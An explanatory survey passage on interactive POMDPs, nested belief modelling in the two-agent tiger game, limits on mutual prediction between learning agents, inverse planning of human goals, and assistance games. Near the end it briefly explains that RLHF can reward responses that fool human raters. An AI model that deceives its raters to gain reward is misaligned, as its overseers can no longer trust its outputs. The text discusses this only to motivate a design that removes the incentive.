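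Even writing down a level-2 belief is difficult. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief consists of two curves over that number, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves, and because a curve can have any shape, no fixed number of parameters describes them all. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) concludes that programs need restricted families of curves.

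An agent with a finite nesting level also has no model of agents that reason at its own level or above. A level-2 agent, for example, may mispredict another level-2 agent. But removing the limit leads to impossibility results.

### The tiger game with two agents

In the two-agent tiger game, agents i and j face the same two doors, and each can listen or open a door at every step. The payoffs (10, −100 and −1) and the 85 percent accuracy of the growls are the same as for a single agent. Neither agent's action directly affects the other's payoff, but if either opens a door, the tiger's position for the next step is random. Agent j therefore matters to i only because j can move the tiger, which makes the growls i has already heard useless for locating it. Besides the growl, an agent that listens hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence, which indicates with 90 percent accuracy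 whether the other agent opened a door and which one.

Suppose agent i has no idea where the tiger is and knows that j doesn't either. Agent i listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak. To update its belief, i first solves j's decision problem and finds that j, with a belief of 0.5, will certainly listen. The tiger therefore stays where it is, and j hears a growl that moves its probability for "left" to either 0.85 or 0.15. Agent i then weights each case by the probability of what i heard.

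| Tiger | j's probability for left | Predicted | Probability of i's observation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows add up to 0.85, so i is as sure that the tiger is on the left as it would be alone. But i has also learned about j, despite having no direct evidence of what j heard. The first and third rows add up to 0.745, which is the probability that j now also thinks the tiger is more likely to be on the left.

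If both agents listen again and i hears the same sounds, i's probability for "left" rises to 0.97. With one step remaining, j will open a door only if it has heard two growls from the same side. Agent i can therefore predict that j will open the right door with probability 0.70, listen with probability 0.26 and open the left door with probability 0.04. In the POMDP that treats j as noise, these probabilities stay at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

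Yet this much better prediction does not help i in the last step, because j cannot affect i's payoff then and it no longer matters if the tiger moves afterwards. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 agent with the noise POMDP in games of one, two and three steps, where i initially considers every possible belief of j equally likely. In the one-step game the expected payoffs are identical. The noise figures are also correct there, since an agent with one step left opens a door only if its probability for "left" is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

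With two steps left, the level-1 agent expects to do better because it knows how many steps j has left, whereas the noise POMDP has j opening doors as if every step were its last. Tracking j's beliefs does not yet add to the gain. An agent that will move again has more reason to listen, because what it hears can guide its later choice, so it needs to be more than 90 percent sure before it opens a door. With three steps left, for example, an agent facing the noise opens a door straight away only if it is at least 95.5 percent sure.

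Tracking j's beliefs first helps i in the three-step game. By the second step, i can predict that j will listen with probability 0.966, compared with the fixed 0.8, so i can be much more confident that the growls it has heard will still indicate the tiger's position at the end. It can also use creaks. If i hears one in the first step, the tiger has probably just moved, and j, which now knows nothing about the tiger's position, will not open a door in the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are then enough for i to open the other door, even if it began with a fairly strong belief that the tiger was behind that door.

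The last step brings no gain because of the particular payoffs in this game. In the stag hunt, each hunter's payoff depends directly on the other's choice, so a better prediction can change the right action even in a single round. The tiger game also favors the explicit model, because i knows everything about j except its belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the payoffs each agent expects given its own model, not payoffs from play against an actual opponent. Their comparison measures the value of a correct model, but not how often an agent will have one.

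### Making the computation manageable

An interactive particle filter replaces i's exact probabilities with a sample of possible interactive states, called particles. In the tiger game, each particle is a position of the tiger together with a belief for j. For every particle, the filter solves j's decision problem to find j's action, draws the next physical state, and makes one copy of the particle for each observation j might receive. It weights each copy by the probabilities of j's observation and of i's own, then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate this with two particles, one for each position of the tiger. These become four copies, and the last column of the table above gives their rescaled weights.

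With 1,000 particles at level 1, the filter updated a belief in the tiger game in a third of a second on a desktop computer of the time, while a calculation over a grid of 1,000 points took 85 seconds. At level 2, the filter took nearly 12 minutes and the grid calculation took 77 minutes. The extra level multiplied the filter's running time by about 2,000 because every particle now contained a sample of particles for the level below.

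Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also tested their particle filter on a drone that searches a three-by-three grid for a person on the ground. The person may hear that the drone is near and move, so the drone has to track what the person believes about its position. One update took about 5 seconds at level 1 with 1,000 particles, and 11 minutes at level 2 with only 200. They could not run the grid calculation at level 2.

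Sampling beliefs does not reduce the number of plans. A plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore plan with only a sample of likely observations. *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs* (Perez Barrenechea, 2007) selects a set of beliefs and keeps only the plans that are best for at least one of them. On the tiger game and a machine-maintenance problem, this method reached a given level of performance much faster than the particle filter, at both level 1 and level 2.

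Many of the models that an agent distinguishes lead to the same behaviour. With one step left in the tiger game, every j with a belief between 0.1 and 0.9 listens. Agent i can treat these infinitely many models as one without loss, so three models are enough. Without merging, the number of models can grow exponentially, because each one splits at every step according to what j might observe. Doshi, Zeng and Chen, in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, group models with similar beliefs and keep a fixed number of representatives. The method is approximate, because two nearby beliefs can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold such as 0.9, but they bound the error it can cause in j's predicted policy.

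In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) instead change the problem. In their I-POMDP Lite, agent i is still unsure of the physical state but assumes that j sees it perfectly and believes that i does too. Agent i then needs only a forecast of j's action in each state, which it can compute in advance, and no beliefs about j's beliefs. At level 0 an agent assumes that the other acts at random, and at each higher level it plays a best response to a mixture of the levels below. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of levels and steps, whereas for a full I-POMDP it grows exponentially in both.

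This assumption about j is usually false, but I-POMDP Lite did better than the full I-POMDP in zero-sum games with ten physical states. In one test, the opponent was a level-0 POMDP agent, as the full I-POMDP assumed, yet the I-POMDP player averaged 13.3 and the I-POMDP Lite player averaged 17.4. When the opponent could see the state, the I-POMDP player averaged −37.9 and the I-POMDP Lite player 24.7. The full I-POMDP player, which used the point-based method, ran out of memory when planning three steps ahead, while I-POMDP Lite planned ten steps ahead in 24 seconds.

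Longer planning explains only part of the difference. In a second set of games, with more informative observations, I-POMDP Lite looked only one step ahead but scored 11.2 against the POMDP opponent, while the full I-POMDP player looked two steps ahead and scored 5.7. Hoang and Low attribute some of the advantage to I-POMDP Lite overestimating what its opponent can see, which is a safer error than underestimating it.

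They also tested the forecasting method in a simulation of a self-driving car crossing the path of a human-driven one at a junction. The problem had more than 18,000 states, and both agents could see the full state. Over 800 crossings, level-1 and level-2 agents had lower average penalties for delays and accidents than a level-0 agent. But the human driver was a script that acted as if the self-driving car moved at random, and usually chose the actions least likely to cause a crash. A level-1 agent expects a driver much like this, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would perform with real drivers.

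All these agents know from the start how reliable growls and creaks are, for themselves and for the other agent. *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs*, by Ng, Boakye and colleagues, drops this assumption. It adds counts of past transitions and observations to the interactive state, much as fictitious play counts actions, and uses a particle filter to sample the possible counts along with the other agent's beliefs. In the tiger game, an agent that began with uniform guesses about its own hearing earned more reward as it learned. Increasing the number of particles from 4 to 16 raised its average reward per episode from −15.9 to −1.8 and the computing time from 0.2 to 4.5 seconds.

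Learning about the other agent's hearing was less useful. An agent that learned this earned about as much as one that kept its wrong initial guesses, and less than one that had the correct figures from the start. These agents planned only two steps ahead at level 1, so the result may not carry over to longer games, where an agent has more time to benefit from a better model.

Practical applications have been slow to follow. Ng and colleagues discuss an attempt to apply I-POMDPs to money laundering, where investigators and launderers try to anticipate each other. Fifteen years later, *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes the particle-filter and tree-search methods as tested only on simple games with discrete states.

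Recent systems often still use the I-POMDP to describe the problem, but use neural networks for the difficult parts. *ToMCAT* (2025) defines adaptation to teammates as an I-POMDP, but a teammate's model can be any representation of its private information, including predictions of its future behaviour. *NestRL* (2026), a method for teams of people and AI systems, trains policies one level at a time, each with a fixed set of partners from the level below. It replaces the belief update with a learned summary of the interaction so far. The nesting is used during training, but the finished policy need not contain a prediction about its partner that a designer could inspect.

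Other systems represent the nesting explicitly. *BeliefNest* (2025) gives each agent a simulator of the world as that agent believes it to be. Each simulator contains further simulators for what the agent thinks others believe, and the system adds or removes layers as needed. *AutoToM* (2025) uses interactive states to infer what one person thinks another believes.

### How many levels are worth modelling

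Each level multiplies the computation a full I-POMDP requires, so its designer needs to know how much another level would improve the agent's performance. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, measured this with simulated agents in four zero-sum games. They count orders of theory of mind, which correspond roughly to levels. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

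Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors have just played rock. A zero-order agent predicts from past actions alone, so it expects rock again and plays paper. A first-order agent reasons that its opponent will expect rock and play paper, so it plays scissors. A second-order agent expects its opponent to reason this way and play scissors, so it plays rock. The first- and second-order agents can also use lower orders of reasoning, and they become more confident in a higher order only when it has made a correct prediction that the lower ones missed.

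In each test, de Weerd and colleagues had an agent play 20 games against an opponent one order below it, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. First-order agents beat zero-order ones unless they learned very slowly, and won almost every game when both sides learned fast. Second-order agents did nearly as well against first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones, and a fast-learning third-order agent could even lose to a slow-learning opponent. Fourth-order agents had no advantage over third-order ones, and the faster learner tended to win.

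Rock-paper-scissors allows only three predictions, so a third-order agent in the example above would expect rock, just as a zero-order agent does. To check whether this caused the drop, de Weerd and colleagues ran a version with five actions, each of which still loses to exactly one other. The third-order agents again won by only a small margin. The overall pattern was the same in a bidding game that requires planning over several rounds.

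Results are similar in games where both sides can gain. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, found that first-order reasoning helped trading agents make better offers. Second-order agents did better still because they took into account the offers competitors might make. Reasoning beyond the second order brought smaller gains.

Reviews of this research differ on how many orders of nested beliefs benefit an agent. Albrecht and Stone report no significant gain beyond the second order, citing experiments on rock-paper-scissors and on negotiation. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that the benefit drops after the third order in Coloured Trails, a negotiation game that agents played against each other and against people. The games differ, and the reviews may also differ in how large a gain they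 consider worth counting. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists unpredictable negotiations and negotiations with incomplete information among the settings where higher orders are especially useful.

An extra level of nesting can help only if the other agent reasons deeply enough. People have mostly been measured reasoning at one or two levels, so Ng and colleagues suggest level 2 as the upper limit for modelling a person.

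*Agents That Model Agents* (2026), a design for software agents in mobile networks, chooses the depth of nesting d that maximises V(d) − ℓC(d), where V is the strategic benefit, C is the computation required, and ℓ is larger when the network allows less time. The paper argues for two levels but does not test that choice in an experiment. An agent with one level can read another agent's report but cannot judge how distorted it is, because that requires estimating what the other agent should have reported, given what that agent thinks the receiver believes.

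## Whether agents that model each other can all be right

Two agents with finite levels of nesting cannot both be right about each other, because each assumes that the other reasons less deeply than it does. Suppose they play matching pennies repeatedly, one as the "matcher", which wins if the coins match, and the other as the "mismatcher", which wins if they don't. If the matcher reasons at level 2 and correctly assumes that the mismatcher is at level 1, then the mismatcher wrongly assumes that the matcher is at level 0.

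If each agent tries to predict the other by running its program, with no limit on the nesting, the two programs call each other forever and neither agent ever shows a coin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this regress. The agents can avoid it by treating each other's policies as unknown and learning about them from play, as in type-based reasoning. But then each agent's set of types has to include the policy that the other follows, and that policy is itself a best response to beliefs about a set of types.

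### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that agents that model each other learn to predict each other if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each prior gives positive probability, however small, to the policy the other agent really follows. The theorem covers games repeated forever in which each agent knows its own payoffs, sees every action, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to them. For any margin ε, with probability 1, there is a round after which play stays within ε of play in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, where no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy.

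The proof works because even a tiny prior probability on the other agent's true policy limits how long an agent can go on making bad forecasts. If the matcher gives the mismatcher's true policy a prior probability of one in a million, it gives every possible sequence of play at least a millionth of its true probability. Each round's score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what happened to the forecast probability. The scores add up to the same logarithm for the whole sequence, so their total can never exceed log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20. In a round where the mismatcher shows heads with probability 0.6 and the matcher forecasts 0.5, the average score is 0.029. The matcher can therefore expect to make this error fewer than 700 times, however long the game lasts. Once both agents' forecasts are nearly right, each is playing a best response to something close to the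 other's real behaviour, so their play is an approximate equilibrium.

The forecasts become accurate only for situations that come up. *Belief Learning* explains that the agents' full policies therefore need not form an equilibrium, even when their actions look like one. The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium they reach, and patient agents usually have a great many possible equilibria.

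Repeated matching pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both agents randomise evenly in every round. Agents with a grain of truth must therefore end up randomising almost evenly, even though an agent that maximises expected utility never needs to randomise.

Priors that contain a grain of truth are also hard to find. Kalai and Lehrer give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or forever, but will defect for good once either has defected. Each agent's best response is to cooperate until just before the other is likely to defect, or forever, and to defect for good after any defection. This policy is of the same kind, so the policies each agent considers possible include the one the other actually follows.

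Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the set loses this property if tit-for-tat is added. An agent that thinks it may be facing tit-for-tat can do best by defecting once and then cooperating again, as the planner did in the earlier three-type example, but no policy in the enlarged set does that.

Adding the missing policy to the other agent's set may not solve the problem, because it changes that agent's beliefs and so its best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's set. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and conclude that the sets have to be a fixed point, already containing the best responses to beliefs about the policies in them.

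### The conflict between learning and optimising

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed that in many repeated games, if the agents' beliefs are diverse enough, each agent chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not choose. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003, published in 2005) extended the result to agents that both randomise and optimise only approximately.

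Two agents using fictitious play in matching pennies illustrate the problem. Each assumes that the other's probability of heads is fixed, and would learn it if it were. But the matcher is certain to show heads if it forecasts heads with probability 0.501, and tails if it forecasts heads with probability 0.499. Its behaviour therefore depends on the history in a way that the mismatcher has ruled out, and the reverse is also true. Giving the imagined opponent a longer memory does not help, because if each agent believes that the other responds only to the last k rounds, its own best response requires a memory of more than k rounds.

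Nachbar's general result is that, for a large class of games, the sets of policies that agents consider possible for each other cannot be learnable, consistent and diverse at once, whatever the agents believe. The sets are learnable if each agent comes to predict the other whenever both play policies from them. They are consistent if the policies that each agent considers possible for the other include a best response to the other's own beliefs. They are diverse if they include simple variants of their policies, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped, and a deterministic version of any policy that randomises.

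The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any deterministic policy of the matcher, the evil twin is a policy for the mismatcher that makes the same calculation and then shows the opposite side. The matcher considers the twin possible because the sets are diverse, and a matcher facing the twin would come to predict its coins because the sets are learnable. The matcher would then foresee losing every round, although it could break even by randomising evenly, so no deterministic policy in the set is a best response to the matcher's beliefs. The argument also rules out policies that randomise. If one of those were nearly optimal, a deterministic policy that always chose an action to which the randomising policy gave substantial probability would be nearly optimal too, and that deterministic policy also has an evil twin.

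If the agents care little about the future, the result applies to every game in which neither agent has an action that is always at least as good as its others. It does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because an impatient agent can defect in every round whatever it believes. For more patient agents, Nachbar's proof covers only games in which an agent can guarantee itself more by randomising than by any single action. In matching pennies, for example, randomising guarantees an average of 0, while always showing heads guarantees only −1.

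Such agents can still reach equilibrium under the theorem. Variants of fictitious play converge in many games even though the agents' beliefs are inconsistent in Nachbar's sense. The theorem also allows beliefs that are learnable and consistent but not diverse. For example, if each agent starts out certain of the other's equilibrium policy, both are right and have nothing to learn. But to set up the agents this way, the designer must already have solved the problem that learning was supposed to solve.

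Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that Nachbar's learnability condition is too strong. In one of Nachbar's examples, two agents each win a coin if they choose different sides and each lose one if they choose the same side. The evil twin of a policy in this game is an exact copy of it, so both agents lose every round. An optimising agent would not keep playing this way, so the other agent does not need to be able to learn it. Norman proved that Bayesian agents can learn to play an equilibrium in many coordination games if they need only learn to predict optimal play. In matching pennies, however, the evil twin wins every round, and the conflict remains, at least for agents that heavily discount the future.

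### Rational agents who cannot predict each other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) made the agents unsure of each other's payoffs but placed no restrictions on their priors or on how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a prize, which is an ice cream cone if both show heads, a milkshake if both show tails, and a coke or a bag of chips if they differ. Each agent knows how much it likes each prize but not how much the other does. These tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before play begins.

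Suppose first that two agents care only about the current round and both forecast well. If the matcher is certain to show heads, the mismatcher foresees this and shows tails. But the matcher would foresee that and show tails too. No pair of definite choices is stable, so at least one agent must be randomising.

An agent that optimises exactly will randomise only if its forecast leaves it indifferent between its actions. In Foster and Young's example, the mismatcher forecasts heads with probability 0.127, so it will randomise only if it expects exactly the same value from showing heads as from showing tails. The forecast depends only on past play, so it can take only finitely many values in any given round, while tastes vary continuously. The chance of an exact tie is therefore zero, and in every round at least one agent forecasts badly.

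The proof is longer for patient agents. If both agents forecast well over a long stretch, neither can expect to win much, because the game is almost zero-sum. An agent that was almost certain to show one side would let the other agent win easily, so both must randomise throughout the stretch. Each is then indifferent between showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout. Raising the value of the outcomes an agent can get by showing heads makes the all-heads plan strictly better, so at most one value leaves the agent indifferent, and that value has probability zero.

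This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer, whose result assumes a grain of truth that is missing here. When tastes are drawn from a continuous range, an agent's prior gives zero probability to the other agent's exact tastes.

An outside observer may still find regularities that the agents cannot use, such as the long-run frequencies in fictitious play. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation, so it does not cover an agent willing to randomise between two actions of almost equal value. Its main version concerns zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability, and it assumes small uncertainty about payoffs. It therefore does not rule out accurate prediction in the stag hunt, where both hunters can settle on a definite action. If payoffs can vary without limit, though, any game has some chance of becoming one in which prediction fails.

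### Oracles that answer at random

Leike and colleagues found a fixed point by giving every agent access to the same reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. An agent submits a program, an input and a probability p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, so some questions concern the oracle's own answers. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (If a program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle may assign the missing probability to either output.)

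Random answers resolve questions that would otherwise lead to contradictions. Leike and colleagues describe a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

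Matching pennies works the same way. Suppose each agent asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads than tails, and plays a best response to the answer. If the mismatcher were more likely to show heads, the oracle would answer yes and the matcher would always show heads. The mismatcher would learn this from the oracle and always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out the mismatcher being more likely to show tails, so it must show heads exactly half the time. It can do so only if the oracle's answers about the matcher are also random, which requires the matcher to show heads half the time too. Both agents reach the equilibrium just by maximising expected utility, because the oracle supplies the randomness.

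Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to define a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. An agent in the class can therefore give positive probability to every other agent in it, including those reasoning about it in the same way. This does not conflict with Nachbar's theorem because, as Wyeth and colleagues explain, the theorem's diversity condition requires the class to contain deterministic versions of its own optimal policies, and it may not.

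Leike and colleagues mainly studied agents that do not know the rules of the game. Such an agent can have a grain of truth and still never learn to act well, because it may avoid an action it wrongly believes is disastrous and so never discover the mistake. Their solution was Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. If all the agents do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

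According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian agents in a known repeated game. They supplied a solution in which each agent's forecast is a weighted mixture of all the policies in the class. Their proof requires computable payoffs, so it does not cover Foster and Young's version of matching pennies, where the payoffs are drawn from a continuous range and are almost never computable.

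No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce answers that approach the right one, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage k, it looks for a table of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, and checks a table by running the programs the questions are about for k steps. At stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables.

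The agents also have to share one oracle, which settles part of the coordination problem in advance. In the stag hunt, the choice of reflective oracle could determine whether both hunters go for the stag or both go for the hare.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In all these results, an agent forecasts the rest of the world and treats its own action as a free choice outside the forecast. Meulemans and colleagues studied agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis that such an agent considers describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, so evidence about its own behaviour can change its beliefs about others. This evidence is informative when the agents are alike, for example because they are copies of the same AI model. Earlier proposals for cooperation between similar agents often assumed that they could read each other's source code, but these agents only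 need beliefs about how similar they are. Their prior favours similarity because it gives more probability to universes with short descriptions, and a universe that contains the same program twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents play a single round. The standard argument for defecting assumes that the other agent is equally likely to cooperate whichever action the first agent takes. If the first agent instead expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability r, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3r and defecting has one of 5 − 4r. Cooperating is therefore better if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With a perfect copy, r is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1.

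Replacing q with r is a step from causal to evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner considers only an action's effects. Since its choice has no effect on the twin's, it uses the same q for every action. An evidential reasoner uses the probabilities it would have if it learned that it had taken the action. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would expect its twin to have cooperated too, even though neither choice causes the other.

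Causal theorists object that the twin's choice is already beyond the agent's influence. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. A cooperator therefore gives up at least 1 in exchange for good news about something it cannot change. Evidential theorists can reply that two evidential twins earn 3 each, while two causal twins earn only 1. Causal theorists answer that evidential agents are just lucky in their partners, since either one could have earned 5 by defecting.

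Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theorists, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed's thought experiments, in which causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time. The dispute is about what one copy should do at the moment of play. But a designer who writes the program for both copies causes both choices, so even on the causal theory the designer should make them cooperate.

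Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as a state in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. The objective counterpart, an embedded equilibrium, is based on how similar the agents really are. Agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, but they approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

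This allows agents to be wrong about how similar they are. An agent that always cooperates never sees what its twin does when the agent itself defects, so experience cannot correct a false belief that the twin would have defected too. Two agents could therefore keep cooperating because both overestimate their similarity.

To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles. This prediction method can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same method, and its hypotheses include every computable universe. The researchers present the resulting agents as an ideal standard and see a resemblance to current AI agents built on foundation models, which use a single model to predict both their own actions and their observations.

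## Inferring a person's goals from their actions

In the tiger game, agent i knew what agent j wanted and had to work out only what j believed. An agent that deals with people often knows neither. Inverse planning tries to recover a person's goal from their actions by running a planner backwards. The agent assumes that the person is planning for some goal, works out how probable each candidate goal makes the observed actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

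P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term requires an assumption about how people choose. If the agent assumed that people always take the best action, a single mistake by the person would make the agent permanently rule out the true goal. Most models therefore assume Boltzmann choice, in which a person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they take the best action more often.

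Suppose a person at a fork can go left or right. Under goal A the left path is worth 2 more to them than the right path, and under goal B it is worth 2 less. The agent initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. At β = 1, a person with goal A goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and a person with goal B does so with probability 0.12. Seeing the person go left raises the agent's probability for goal A to 0.88. At β = 0.2 the two probabilities of going left are 0.60 and 0.40, so the same observation raises the probability of goal A only to 0.60. If the next fork offers the same values, the agent can use its updated probabilities to predict that the person will go left again with probability 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 0.2.

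An agent that assumes people are more rational than they are will be overconfident about their goals. Suppose helping the person towards A is worth 5 if A is their goal and −20 if it isn't, and waiting is worth 0, so the agent should help only if A is more than 80 percent likely. If it assumes β = 1, it helps after a single step left and expects to gain 2. If the person's β is really 0.2, it picks the wrong goal 40 percent of the time and loses 5 on average. With the right β, it would have waited until the person had taken four steps left in a row.

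The agent can also treat β as unknown. If it initially considers β = 1 and β = 0.2 equally likely, seeing a person go left and then right leaves the probability of A at 0.5 but raises the probability of β = 0.2 to 0.70. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models people this way, with types that combine a person's tastes and their degree of rationality.

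In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals like this. Sixteen participants watched animations of an "alien" moving through a maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the alien walked around a wall. If the wall had a gap, participants thought the alien less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the wall, since it could have taken the shortcut. The model predicted this too. The version that best fitted the participants' ratings allowed the alien to change its goal along the way, which gives old moves less weight, much as weighted fictitious play does with old observations.

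### Inferring false beliefs

The maze model assumes that the alien can see everything. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) replaces this assumption with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), so that the observer infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tests a fuller version.

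In the main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although that truck never came to campus that day.

Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together. Suppose Korean food is worth 5 to the student, Lebanese food is worth less, and looking behind the building is worth -2. If Mexican food is worth 10 to him, the detour is worthwhile only if he thinks the Mexican truck has at least a 40 percent chance of being there. If it is worth 15, a 20 percent chance is enough. An observer who sees only the detour therefore cannot tell whether he likes Mexican food moderately and is fairly confident the truck is there, or likes it more and is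 less confident.

The model multiplies the probabilities that the student sees certain things from where he stands, that he revises his beliefs in a certain way, and that he then acts as he did, assuming Boltzmann choice. Baker and colleagues compared the outputs of this model and three simpler ones with the average ratings of 16 participants, and the table gives the correlations. The last column covers a task in which participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone looking for lunch.

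| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model matched the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to the participants' answers, and it did worse on everything else. The full model's success with desires came almost entirely from differences between seven broad kinds of scenario, and it did not predict the differences within each kind. The researchers also left out five of the 78 scenarios because the walker in them did not behave rationally.

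These correlations measure agreement with human observers. They cannot show whether the observers were right, because the walker was a triangle on a screen and had no desires. They are good evidence that people interpret each other by something like inverse planning, but weaker evidence that inverse planning correctly infers what people want.

### Adding words

The same calculation can include what a person says. After one step left at β = 1, the odds in favour of goal A are 7.4 to 1. If the person then says something that is four times as likely under goal B, and the words and the step are independent given the goal, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1 and the probability of A drops to 0.65.

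Writing down by hand how likely a remark is under each goal is hard, and recent systems use language models for this kind of estimate. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian calculation and has a language model estimate how likely each action is, given a goal and a belief. *AutoToM* also automatically chooses which beliefs, goals and observations to include, and works with or without utterances. The main reason to keep the Bayesian structure is that a network trained to output the answer may learn shortcuts that fail in new situations, as *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) notes. But *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to answer in a single pass, using a planner's estimates of how likely each action is as the training signal.

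*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses inferred beliefs to evaluate statements about what an agent believes. Participants watched a character solve a puzzle with doors, keys and hidden objects, and judged statements about what it believed. A model that inferred the character's beliefs from its plans and then checked the statements against those beliefs matched the participants' judgments much better than models that left out the character's mind or its plans.

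### Assistance games

A machine that helps a person also changes what that person does next, so it can't simply infer the goal and then act. An assistance game treats the person and the machine as players with a shared reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the machine has only a prior over it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

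If the person's policy is fixed, the machine faces an ordinary POMDP with θ as part of the hidden state. It needs a model of how the person acts for each θ, and plays a best response to that model. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, had made a similar proposal for a robot with a human teacher. They expected such a robot to ask for clarification, or to interrupt and say it had already understood, whenever this raised its expected utility. Programmers would not have to write rules for these behaviors.

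Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI assistants that rewards responses people rate highly, so a response that fools the rater gets as much reward as a good one. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, so the machine gains nothing by deceiving the person, and it has a reason to ask when it is unsure of θ. But the machine learns about θ only through its model of the person, so an error in that model can lead it to pursue the wrong goal.

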